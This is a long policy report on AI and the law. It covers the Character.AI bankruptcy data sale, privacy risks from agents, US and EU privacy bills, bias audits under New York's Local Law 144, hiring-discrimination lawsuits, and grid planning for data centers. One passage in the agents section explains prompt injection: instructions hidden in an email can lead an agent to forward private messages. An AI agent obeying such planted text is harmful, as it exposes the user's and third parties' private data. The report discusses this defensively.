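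Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the auction covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The attorneys general say that some chats contain explicit sexual exchanges, and that in others users told "therapist" characters about self-harm or eating disorders. Each chat comes with the user's profile and internet address, and a risk score if the company had flagged the user.

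They objected mainly that the deal did not limit what a buyer could do with this material. The buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honor requests to delete data. They also complained that the contract did not name the backers of the only disclosed bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition. Its backers had set it up one day before Character.AI chose it. Character.AI then revealed that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was backing the bid, and a judge approved it as the lead bidder.

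US bankruptcy law generally encourages a failed company to sell what it owns, because the proceeds go to its creditors. Since 2005, a company whose privacy policy prohibited passing customer data to outsiders has been able to sell that data only if the sale is consistent with the policy or a court approves it. The court must first have an independent privacy ombudsman appointed and hold a hearing, and it cannot approve the sale if someone shows that it would break other laws. Character.AI's policy told users, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argued that the sale was illegal under federal and state law and that bankruptcy "should not be used to sidestep these consumer protections".

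These protections have gaps. Many companies' privacy policies let them transfer data if they sell the business, so a sale under such a clause is consistent with the policy. California's privacy act does not count a transfer in bankruptcy as a sale of data if the buyer takes over the business and keeps using the data as the act allows. The bankruptcy code also defines personal information mainly as names, addresses, and phone and card numbers. Other information counts only if it is tied to one of these and would help someone identify or contact the customer. A confession to an AI therapist therefore fits the definition less well than a phone number does, even though it is far more sensitive.

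Even where the law doesn't limit how a buyer uses the data, pressure from the states can lead the buyer to accept limits. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, many states objected to the sale of its customers' data, and the buyer agreed to follow the company's privacy policies. Deleting old conversations on a schedule while a company is still solvent protects users more dependably, because those conversations can't then be sold in a bankruptcy.

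### Assistants that act

An agent with access to a user's mailbox handles information about other people who never agreed to this. Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange dinner with a friend. The agent searches the user's mail, finds a message in which the friend mentions chemotherapy, and asks the restaurant about food safety for cancer patients. Only the user agreed to the search, and the company running the agent has no practical way to notify the friend. The GDPR's household exemption may cover the user, but it does not cover the company.

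Data minimization would help if agents got narrower access. This agent needed two calendars and perhaps a list of allergies, not ten years of email. But users tend to grant broad access because they do not know in advance what a task will require, and an agent that keeps asking for permission saves them less time.

Broad access also makes an agent's mistakes more harmful. An attacker can hide instructions in an email, and an agent that reads the email may follow them and forward private messages. The GDPR already requires companies to keep personal data secure, so the legal duty is clear enough. Developers have had more trouble preventing these attacks, because a language model processes its user's instructions and the text of a stranger's email in much the same way.

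Agents that screen job applicants or prospective tenants raise the problem that Article 22 addresses. In September 2025, California's privacy agency completed some of the most detailed US rules on this problem. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in significant decisions, including those about jobs, loans, housing, education and health care. A business must tell people before it uses the technology on them, explain on request how it reached a decision and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

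A business cannot avoid California's rules on automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The employee must know how to interpret the output, consider other relevant information and have the authority to change the result. But if a recruiter meets these conditions, software that ranks applicants falls outside the rules, even if the ranking strongly influences which applications the recruiter reads carefully. Businesses that already use such technology have until January 1, 2027 to comply, so nobody yet knows how well the rules work. Colorado has also passed a law on automated decisions.

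### Consent or limits in American law

Republicans in the US House of Representatives want to replace state privacy laws with a single national one. Their SECURE Data Act, sponsored by John Joyce of Pennsylvania, would let consumers correct and delete their data and opt out of its sale, of targeted advertising, and of profiling used for decisions with legal effects. Companies would need consent to process sensitive data. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general would enforce the law, and individuals could not sue.

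The sharpest criticism at a hearing on June 3, 2026, concerned the bill's data minimization rule, which would limit companies to data that is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for the purposes they disclose. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, said companies could do as they pleased so long as they disclosed it in a privacy policy, which few consumers read and none can change. Her objection is especially strong for AI, because if a company discloses that it collects data to develop and improve AI, almost any conversation is relevant to that purpose.

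Some Republicans had doubts as well. Kat Cammack of Florida thought companies should have to get people's active agreement before sharing their data. Cliff Bentz of Oregon said he often scrolls quickly through policies and clicks "yes".

The other fight was over preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. Gus Bilirakis, who chairs the subcommittee, argued that the existing patchwork confuses businesses and leaves people in the other states unprotected. Supporters also said that a single standard would help AI companies innovate, according to IANS (2026), in *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection*. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the full committee, objected that Maryland could no longer ban the sale of sensitive data and that Californians would lose their right to have all data brokers delete their records in one step. (Data brokers are companies that collect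 and sell personal information.)

The bill would give new rights to people in the 28 states without a general privacy law and take some away from people in the strictest states, so both sides are right about who would gain and who would lose. Congress could instead set a minimum and let states go beyond it, but companies would still face different rules in different states. There appears to have been no vote on the bill by early December.

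State legislatures have found more agreement. The day after the hearing, the Massachusetts House passed a privacy bill 146 to 0, as WBUR's *Mass. House unanimously passes data privacy bill* (2026) reported. The state Senate had already passed its own version 40 to 0, so the two chambers still had to agree on a common text. The House bill would require companies to get clear consent before selling or sharing sensitive data and would ban all sales of precise location data. Individuals could sue the largest data holders, but only the attorney general could act against smaller companies.

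The ban on selling location data is the strongest of these measures for dealing with AI. It applies even if nobody reads a privacy policy or foresees what a model could infer from a year of someone's movements. But it covers only one kind of data, and a model might work out where someone lives and works from their messages and photographs instead.

### Europe's plan to ease AI training

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) puts the promised saving at €5 billion by 2029. Two of the proposed changes matter most for AI.

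One proposed change concerned the definition of personal data. Companies often replace names in a dataset with codes and keep the key separately. Under the Commission's proposal, the coded data would not necessarily count as personal for a company without the means to identify anyone, even if another company could. The results of Lermen and colleagues show why this is risky for ordinary writing, since a model may be able to identify the writer without the key.

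EU member states rejected this change. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, their joint position, agreed in October 2026, keeps the current definition and adds standards for coding data in this way. The EU's data protection authorities had also opposed the Commission's version.

The other change survived in modified form. A new Article 88bis would state that companies can rely on legitimate interest, without consent, when they use personal data to develop or operate AI. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Daten-Omnibus* that AI companies often do this already, though lawyers dispute whether it is legal. Rudl (2026) notes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that people would keep their right to object.

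The Austrian privacy group noyb thinks the change does much more than confirm current practice. In noyb's *AI* (2026), founder Max Schrems calls the change "a digital expropriation of Europeans". The group argues that companies could use decades of chats and social media posts, including those of people who have never been their customers. It adds that the safeguards in the text only repeat duties that would apply anyway.

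The disagreement is about whether a company must still weigh its own interests against those of the people concerned. A company relying on legitimate interest must normally do this, and a court could read the new article as keeping that requirement. noyb reads the article as settling the question in the company's favor. Even if the requirement remains, the right to object is of little use to people who don't know that a company has their data.

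noyb also predicts that the change would mostly benefit large American companies, because few European ones have as much data or money. European business groups disagree about the value of simpler rules. Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish employers' federation, describes seven amendments that Nordic business organizations want in order to take the simplification further.

None of this is law yet, and the existing GDPR applies until the European Parliament and the member states agree. The Parliament must agree on its own position before it can negotiate, and Rudl expected it to do so in February 2027. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) counted more than 1,000 amendments on privacy proposed by its members. In December Svenskt Näringsliv reported that a split within the largest party group, the center-right EPP, had paused the Parliament's talks.

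### Surveillance with purchased data

The Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* in 2018 that US police generally need a warrant to get a week of someone's location records from a phone company. But apps also collect location data, and data brokers sell it to anyone who will pay, including government agencies. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think the ruling required a warrant for data it bought.

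The gap is older than today's AI, but it mattered less when people had to do the analysis. Amodei warns that AI could examine widely available information on a huge scale and infer the most private details of every citizen's life, which current civil liberties law was not written to handle. The experiment on Hacker News users cost $1 to $4 a person. At that rate, an agency would spend roughly $100,000 to $400,000 trying to identify the people behind 100,000 accounts that had criticized the government. Many of the results would be wrong, which could harm people who had nothing to do with the accounts.

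Amodei wants Congress to stop agencies from buying such data for bulk analysis. A bill with a similar aim, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, passed the House 219 to 199 in April 2024 but never became law. It would have barred police and intelligence agencies from buying certain data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. Amodei also proposes that anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution or a fine, should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. This would help people defend themselves in court, but it would not help those who never learn that an agency is watching them.

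European law is stricter about some methods but also has gaps. The EU's AI Act bans building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet, and it tightly restricts live facial recognition by police in public places. Neither the Act nor the GDPR covers national security. Enforcement against foreign companies is also difficult. Clearview AI, an American company, built a face search engine for police from online photographs. The French privacy regulator fined it €20 million in 2022, then added a €5.2 million penalty in 2023 because Clearview had not complied with its order.

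The Biden administration opposed the 2024 bill on security grounds, arguing that its exceptions were too narrow to be workable and that foreign adversaries and private companies could still buy data that American agencies could not. The point about adversaries is a good argument against a ban that applies only to American agencies, but a weaker one for letting those agencies buy the data, because a ban on selling it, like the one in the Massachusetts bill for precise locations, would restrict all buyers. Private companies that buy the data also lack the government's power to arrest people.

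A harder objection is that bulk data can reveal suspects nobody was looking for, such as the owner of a phone that appeared near several bombings. An agency cannot get an ordinary warrant for this search because it has no person to name. A court could instead approve the search itself, limit the places and dates it covers, and require the agency to delete everyone else's records. Agencies would still lose the ability to search everyone's movements for patterns without a specific crime to investigate, which is the use critics of bulk surveillance most want to prevent.

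## Do bias audits work, and can they be applied to general-purpose AI?

A rejected job applicant can sometimes obtain their own file under privacy law, but one file rarely reveals discrimination. A bias audit compares the outcomes of many applicants to test whether an automated tool treats groups differently. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law in the world to require such audits for commercial hiring software. Researchers and officials have since examined it closely enough to show where bias audits work and where they fail.

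### A bias audit step by step

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers and employment agencies that use software to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. They must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year, publish a summary of the results on their website, and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using it. The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

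An employer first decides whether the law covers its software. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits the law to software whose score, ranking or recommendation is the only criterion, counts for more than any other criterion, or is used to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. The law therefore does not cover an employer that gives a résumé score and an interview equal weight.

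If the law applies, the employer hires an auditor who had no part in making, selling or using the tool and has no financial stake in the companies involved. The auditor normally uses historical data, which are records of real people the tool has assessed, and several employers can pool their records. If there are too few records for a statistically significant result, the auditor may use "test data" from another source and must explain where it came from.

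The auditor then calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who advance, and divides it by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. The auditor does this for men and women, for each racial and ethnic group, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

Suppose 60 of 200 men and 33 of 150 women advance. The rates are 30% and 22%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.22 divided by 0.30, or 0.73. This is below the threshold in the four-fifths rule, a guideline federal agencies adopted in 1978, which generally treats a ratio under 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. The table shows how easily a tool's result can change.

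| Applicants who advance | Men's rate | Women's rate | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 200 men, 33 of 150 women | 30% | 22% | Women, 0.73 |
| 60 of 200 men, 36 of 150 women | 30% | 24% | Women, 0.80 |
| 3 of 10 men, 2 of 9 women | 30% | 22% | Women, 0.74 |
| 3 of 10 men, 3 of 9 women | 30% | 33% | Men, 0.90 |

With 19 applicants, one more successful woman would turn an apparent bias against women into a slight advantage for them. Even in the larger example, three more successful women would raise the ratio to 0.8. If the tool treated both sexes alike, a gap as big as the original one would still arise by chance about 9% of the time.

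The four-fifths rule has the opposite problem with large samples, where it can miss real discrimination. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to more than 100 big companies. Employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names about two percentage points less often than those with distinctively white names, whose contact rate was roughly 25%. The experiment was large enough to rule out chance, but the impact ratio would be about 0.92, well above the rule's 0.8 threshold.

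Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, such as four-fifths, that a tool must meet. In one of the city's hypothetical examples of a proper audit, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women and 0.47 for white men. An employer with these results could publish them and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. Other laws against discrimination still apply, so the published figures could help an applicant who sues.

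For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss disparities that matter to applicants, such as in who gets an interview. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top ten scorers and nine of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.11.

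### What happened when the law took effect

In late 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for the documents the law requires, spending up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. Wright and colleagues report in *Null Compliance* (2024) that the students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among 391 employers. Only 11 employers had published both.

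Widespread violations of the law could explain these numbers, but so could other things. An employer with no published report may not use such software, may have decided that its managers give the score too little weight for the law to apply, may have put the report somewhere hard to find, or may be breaking the law. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, and Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance". They wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. Nobody has measured whether that protected applicants from a biased tool or left the decisions to people who were more biased.

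The results that employers published were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, score below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The penalties help explain why employers withhold audits. An employer that ignores Local Law 144 risks at most $1,500 a day per violation, or $547,500 over a year. Lawyers may reasonably advise a client not to publish, because a ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

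*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found less favorable results in a later and larger collection of 44 published reports, which contained 116 audits. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had a ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less with the Cornell figure than it seems to, because an audit may contain dozens of ratios and counts toward the 53% if even one is below 0.8.

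Data quality is a bigger worry than either figure. One audit used test data with scores from a random number generator, and another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. Such audits cannot show how the tool treats real applicants. Most reports used historical data, but when employers had pooled their records, readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer named on the report.

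Many applicants also decline to state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits were missing this information for some applicants. Suppose the earlier example of 200 men and 150 women also included 50 applicants of unknown sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would fall to 33 of 200 and their impact ratio to 0.55. If the tool advanced all 50 instead, women would do better than men. Gerchick and colleagues ran this calculation on the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that putting every missing person in one group is an extreme assumption. When they gave the missing applicants the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

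City officials did little to correct any of this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of the law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The staff also tested the city's complaints line, and 75% of their calls never reached the department.

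The 32 companies came from lists compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, as Timko and Schmidt note in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Every company on those lists had published something, so the department was inspecting the employers least likely to be ignoring the law. (Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, conducts bias audits itself and benefits when employers expect stricter enforcement.)

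The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the software. But it declined to look for violations without first receiving a complaint, or to find out why complaints were rare. A likely reason is that applicants do not know when an employer has used the software.

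The department has since become more ambitious. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a bigger budget, more staff, a new data analysis division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Algorithmic decisions are among the department's priorities, and WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Pricing and subscriptions are also high priorities, so it is unclear how much of the new capacity will go to hiring software.

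Local Law 144 is therefore in force but hardly enforced, and nobody has shown that it reduces discrimination. Showing that would require audits of the same tool over several years, but Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some employers had replaced the old report at the same web address. They recommend a public registry run by the enforcing agency, a standard format, a duty to keep old audits available, and audits that cover more than race and sex. These changes would cost little and make the audits easier to check, but employers would still not have to act on a bad result.

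### Why general-purpose models are harder to audit

A conventional screening tool does one job and leaves a record of whom it selected. A recruiter might use a general-purpose chatbot to summarize applications, compare two finalists and draft interview questions, none of which has to produce a score. If a summary of a woman's résumé leaves out her best project, she may not get the job as a result, but an auditor has no selection rate to calculate. The employer probably has no record of everyone whose résumé the recruiter pasted into the chatbot, let alone of their race and sex.

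Results also depend on the model and on what the user asks it to do. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five widely used models score about 361,000 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names. The models gave women higher scores than equally qualified men, and Black men lower scores than others. The differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points.

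A year earlier, Wilson and Caliskan had found the opposite for women in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. They used three language models to match résumés to job descriptions, changing only the names. The models favored white-associated names in 85% of the comparisons and women's names in only 11%. Both experiments found a disadvantage for Black men, but their results for women differ, perhaps because one set of models graded résumés and the other ranked them by similarity to a job description. Neither result shows that AI in general favors men or women, and an employer could not safely rely on either to predict the effect of its own prompt.

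By late 2026 the models in both experiments were long out of date, and audits can become outdated in the same way. New York requires a new audit every year, but a developer may replace a model several times a year. A vendor can change the model inside a hiring product without changing the product's name, and the employer may never find out. Few of the New York reports identify a version, so readers usually cannot tell whether an audit describes the current software.

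Biased AI recommendations can also sway the people who read them. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 kinds of job with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without a recommendation, or with an unbiased one, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the AI strongly favored one racial group, they followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. The participants were not making real hires, and a recruiter who has to work with the new employee might take more care. Still, the experiment casts doubt on New York's exemption for employers who treat a score as one factor among several, because the score may already have shaped the other factors, including the interviewer's impression of the candidate.

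Auditing only the model or only the recruiters will miss this effect. A sensible audit would test a particular use, meaning a named version of a model with a fixed prompt and fixed criteria, together with the staff who act on its answers. The employer could submit pairs of résumés that differ only in the name, compare the results, and repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model or someone rewrites the prompt. This requires no information about real applicants' race or sex, and running a few thousand pairs costs little. But names are a crude stand-in for a person's background. A model that marks applicants down for a five-year career break would pass the test and still disadvantage mothers, so the employer would also have to monitor who gets hired.

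The EU has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, but no developer can test every prompt that a recruiter might write.

### The retreat from duties to prevent discrimination

Colorado's AI act, passed in May 2024, went further than New York's law. It required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination when software played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Deployers would have had to assess their systems every year and report any discrimination they found to the state's attorney general, so an employer could not simply have published a terrible impact ratio and kept using the system.

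Governor Jared Polis signed the act but said publicly that it might drive AI companies away, and he objected that it regulated outcomes even where nobody had meant to discriminate. Businesses complained that "reasonable care" was vague and that the assessments would be a heavy burden on small companies. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump singled out the Colorado act, arguing that it might force models to give false answers to avoid unequal results.

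The legislature postponed the act, then replaced it in 2026 with a law that takes effect in January 2027. Under the new law, companies that use automated systems in such decisions must give notice, keep records, and provide for human review. These duties are easier to understand and cheaper to meet than the original duty of care, and the records could help a person who later sues. But somebody must first suspect discrimination, and an applicant who knows only that software was involved has little reason to. Human review will not help much either if the reviewer sees the software's recommendation first and defers to it. Colorado dropped the original duty of care before gaining any experience of it, so there will be no evidence of whether it would have worked.

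The European Union has delayed the AI Act's requirements for hiring software but has not dropped them. The Act classes hiring software as a high-risk system, its term for AI used in listed sensitive areas or built into regulated products. The developer must examine the training data for bias, take steps to correct any bias, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. In most cases the developer of a hiring tool certifies its own compliance, so the Act relies less on outside auditors than New York does. But it requires action on a known problem, which New York's law does not.

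These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Lawmakers moved the date to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Commission argued that the technical standards spelling out the requirements were late, and that companies could not be expected to comply without them. Several member states had also not yet set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Critics replied that the delay would leave applicants and borrowers unprotected and reward companies that had put off preparing. Most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt until their makers significantly change the design, so the delay could also exempt hiring products released during the extra 16 months.

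The same package made one part of bias testing easier. An auditor who does not know applicants' ethnicity cannot calculate an impact ratio for it, and the GDPR tightly restricts the use of such data. The original AI Act let developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to find and correct bias, under strict safeguards. The amendment extends this permission to deployers and to other kinds of AI, which addresses the problem of missing data that made most of the New York audits unreliable. However, more companies will hold records of people's ethnicity or health, which could be stolen or misused by a later owner. Europe's data protection authorities accepted the purpose but wanted to limit the exception to cases where biased results could do serious harm.

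In the United States, federal policy turned against disparate-impact liability, the legal theory behind the impact ratio. A disparate-impact claim challenges a practice that disadvantages a group without a good business reason, even if unintentionally. The Supreme Court accepted such claims in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, and Congress wrote them into employment law in 1991. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing such liability as far as the law allowed. Later that year the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces workplace discrimination law, told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact.

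According to the order, the theory makes almost any difference between groups suspect, which pushes employers to balance their workforce by race instead of judging individuals. Employers do face that pressure. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. An employer that adjusts its scores by race after a bad audit could face the same kind of claim. It is legally safer to look for a tool that produces smaller differences between groups before anyone has applied.

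The objection to abandoning disparate impact is especially strong for software. A plaintiff can ask a manager about their motives, but a model trained on ten years of hiring decisions has none. If it marks down graduates of a historically Black college because the company seldom hired them before, a rule against intentional discrimination may never apply. Applicants can still bring disparate impact claims themselves, because an executive order cannot repeal an act of Congress, but they have lost the help of an agency that could investigate their claims for free.

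### Lawsuits, inspections and outside research

The biggest test of private lawsuits is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used its system. Suits over hiring usually target employers, but in 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case against the vendor continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, describes the case as a test of whether AI hiring companies can be held responsible for discrimination. The court has also allowed claims under California law because Workday is headquartered there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

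More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination part of the case. In November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up this group and to refuse to let other applicants sue together over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the company's arguments. People in the age discrimination group must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them, and the company says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority. It also says that each employer chooses which features to switch on and makes its own decisions, and that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from the nearly 500 that had not.

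These are one side's arguments, and the judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. The arguments still show how hard it is to prove discrimination after the fact. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data Workday handed over contained no ages. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that researchers and job seekers could not otherwise get, but only if someone kept them. Colorado's record-keeping duty would help future plaintiffs, as long as the records include the software's recommendation as well as the final decision.

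Discrimination is much easier to prove when the software contains an explicit rule. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle the EEOC's claim that its system automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant had discovered this by applying twice with the same details but different birth dates, and only the application with the later birth date got an interview. A modern language model seldom contains such a simple rule, so one pair of applications would rarely be enough evidence.

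California regulations that took effect in October 2025 link bias audits to lawsuits. A court hearing a job discrimination claim can consider whether the employer tested its software for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. An employer that tests and fixes its tool is therefore better placed in court than one that never tested it. This gives employers a better incentive than New York's rules, under which publishing a bad result is riskier than hiding it. But the California regulations also add to what PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) calls "an increasingly complex compliance landscape" for employers.

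Regulators can also inspect the tools directly, without waiting for a victim to come forward. Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, audited several providers of AI recruitment tools and published the results in November 2024. It found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names. It made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted nearly all of them in full. Job seekers could not have learned about these problems from a careers page. But participation was voluntary, and a provider with more to hide might have refused, so regulators need the power to require audits. The New York comptroller's findings show that inspectors also need to be able to recognize a bad audit.

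Outside researchers cost the public less and have found many of the known problems, including most of those in New York. They can test a public chatbot at any time. Commercial hiring software is harder to reach, because vendors sell it only to employers and their contracts may forbid testing. In *Sandvig v. Barr* in 2020, a federal judge in Washington ruled that researchers would not be committing a crime under the federal hacking law if they carried out their plan to test for discrimination with fake profiles that broke websites' terms of service. The ruling did not give researchers a right of access. Legislators could require vendors to give approved researchers a test account, so they could submit invented résumés and see the scores. This would put no real applicant's data at risk, and researchers could resubmit the same résumés each time the vendor changed the model.

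## How can power grids be planned for AI demand that may not arrive?

A mistake in grid planning is harder to correct than a bad privacy law or audit rule, which legislators can amend. A power line takes years to build, lasts for decades and stays on customers' bills whether or not anyone uses it. Utilities risk shortages and high prices if they build too little for AI data centers, but if they build too much, households may have to pay for lines and power plants that hardly anyone needs.

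### How a data center gets power

The largest AI data centers draw as much power as a city. One gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. A large load is a single customer big enough to need its own grid study.

PJM Interconnection, the largest US grid operator, runs the transmission network and wholesale electricity markets in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees PJM, while state regulators control what utilities charge homes and businesses. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) describes how a new customer connects to PJM's grid.

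The developer first asks the local utility for a connection. The utility studies whether its lines and substations can carry the extra load safely and works out what it would need to add. Additions to the shared grid, called network upgrades, range from a new transformer to a long high-voltage line. PJM then checks that the utility's plan does not make the wider grid less reliable, and it may find that the region needs new lines as well.

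A company that applies directly to PJM for new transmission service must pay for every upgrade its request makes necessary. But when an existing utility takes on a data center as a customer, everyone in that utility's zone shares the cost of local upgrades. For major regional lines, PJM divides half the cost among all its zones by their share of demand, and the other half according to which zones use the line. Buckeye Power, an Ohio cooperative, told FERC that about 10 GW of demand growth in Dominion's zone, driven largely by data centers, had led to some $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM.

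The data center also needs power plants that can meet its demand on the hottest and coldest days. PJM runs a capacity market to secure them. In each auction, plant owners offer to be available during a future year, and all the winners receive the same price per megawatt. Electricity suppliers pay the bill roughly in proportion to their customers' peak demand, and pass the cost on to those customers.

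Recent auctions have not attracted enough plants. The one for the year starting in June 2027 fell 6.6 GW short of what PJM needs for reliability (FERC, 2026). Auction prices also have a cap and a floor, which FERC extended in April 2026 (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension*, 2026). The cap protects households from extreme prices, but it limits what investors can earn from a new plant, so it may prolong the shortage.

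### Why forecasts run high

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, estimated in late 2024 that US data centers of all kinds used 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, or 4.4% of the national total. It expected them to use between 325 and 580 terawatt-hours in 2028. The gap between those two figures equals the output of 29 large nuclear reactors running nonstop for a year. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments, put worldwide data center use at 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and expected about 945 in 2030. Its scenarios for 2035 ranged from 700 to 1,700 terawatt-hours.

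Regional forecasts are no steadier. PJM serves about 10 GW of large computing sites today and expects up to 30 GW more by 2030 (PJM, 2026). *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026) gives PJM's figure for possible growth by 2038 as 70 GW. Commonwealth Edison, the utility for the Chicago area, told PJM to expect 11 GW of extra demand by 2040, 6 GW more than it had predicted a year earlier.

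Forecasts run high partly because developers ask several utilities to connect the same project. Suppose a company wants one 500 MW site and applies to three utilities, planning to build wherever it can get power first. If all three report the request, the regional forecast rises by 1,500 MW, and at least 1,000 MW of that will never exist. Other applicants have no tenant or financing yet and hope to sell a site that comes with a grid connection. A utility has little reason to be skeptical of these requests, because it earns a regulated profit on the lines it builds.

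The world may not make enough chips for even all the credible projects. London Economics, a consultancy working for an environmental law group, calculated in 2025 that American grid operators' forecasts could come true only if the United States used about 90% of the new AI chips made worldwide through 2030.

PJM can't easily remove duplicate requests because it keeps no queue of large loads and relies on utilities to report them. In 2026 it began requiring utilities to ask customers whether they have made the same request elsewhere, and to give state regulators a chance to comment. For projects due in the next few years, PJM wants firm commitments, such as a signed service or construction contract, and it treats later projects as less certain. For the first time, it also hired an outside consultant, Charles River Associates, to study data center demand (PJM, 2026). A signed contract is much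 better evidence than an inquiry, but how much better depends on what the customer would lose by walking away.

### Making the customer pay for what it ordered

Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on equipment to serve a company's planned 1,000 MW data center, but the company builds only 400 MW. If the company pays only for the capacity it uses, it covers $400 million, and the utility's million households pay the other $600 million, or $600 each. A contract requiring the company to pay for at least 85% of the capacity it ordered would reduce each household's share to $150.

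The length of the contract matters as much as the percentage. Suppose the equipment lasts 40 years and the utility recovers an equal part of its cost each year, leaving out interest:

| Arrangement | Data center pays | Cost per household |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for the 400 MW it uses, for 40 years | $400 million | $600 |
| Pays an 85% minimum for 40 years | $850 million | $150 |
| Pays an 85% minimum for 12 years, then for the 400 MW it uses | $535 million | $465 |
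| Pays an 85% minimum for 12 years, then closes | $255 million | $745 |

If the data center closes after 12 years, each household pays more than it would have if the data center had stayed open with no minimum. The utility might find another customer for the equipment, which is more likely for a line near a growing city than for a substation built for one remote site.

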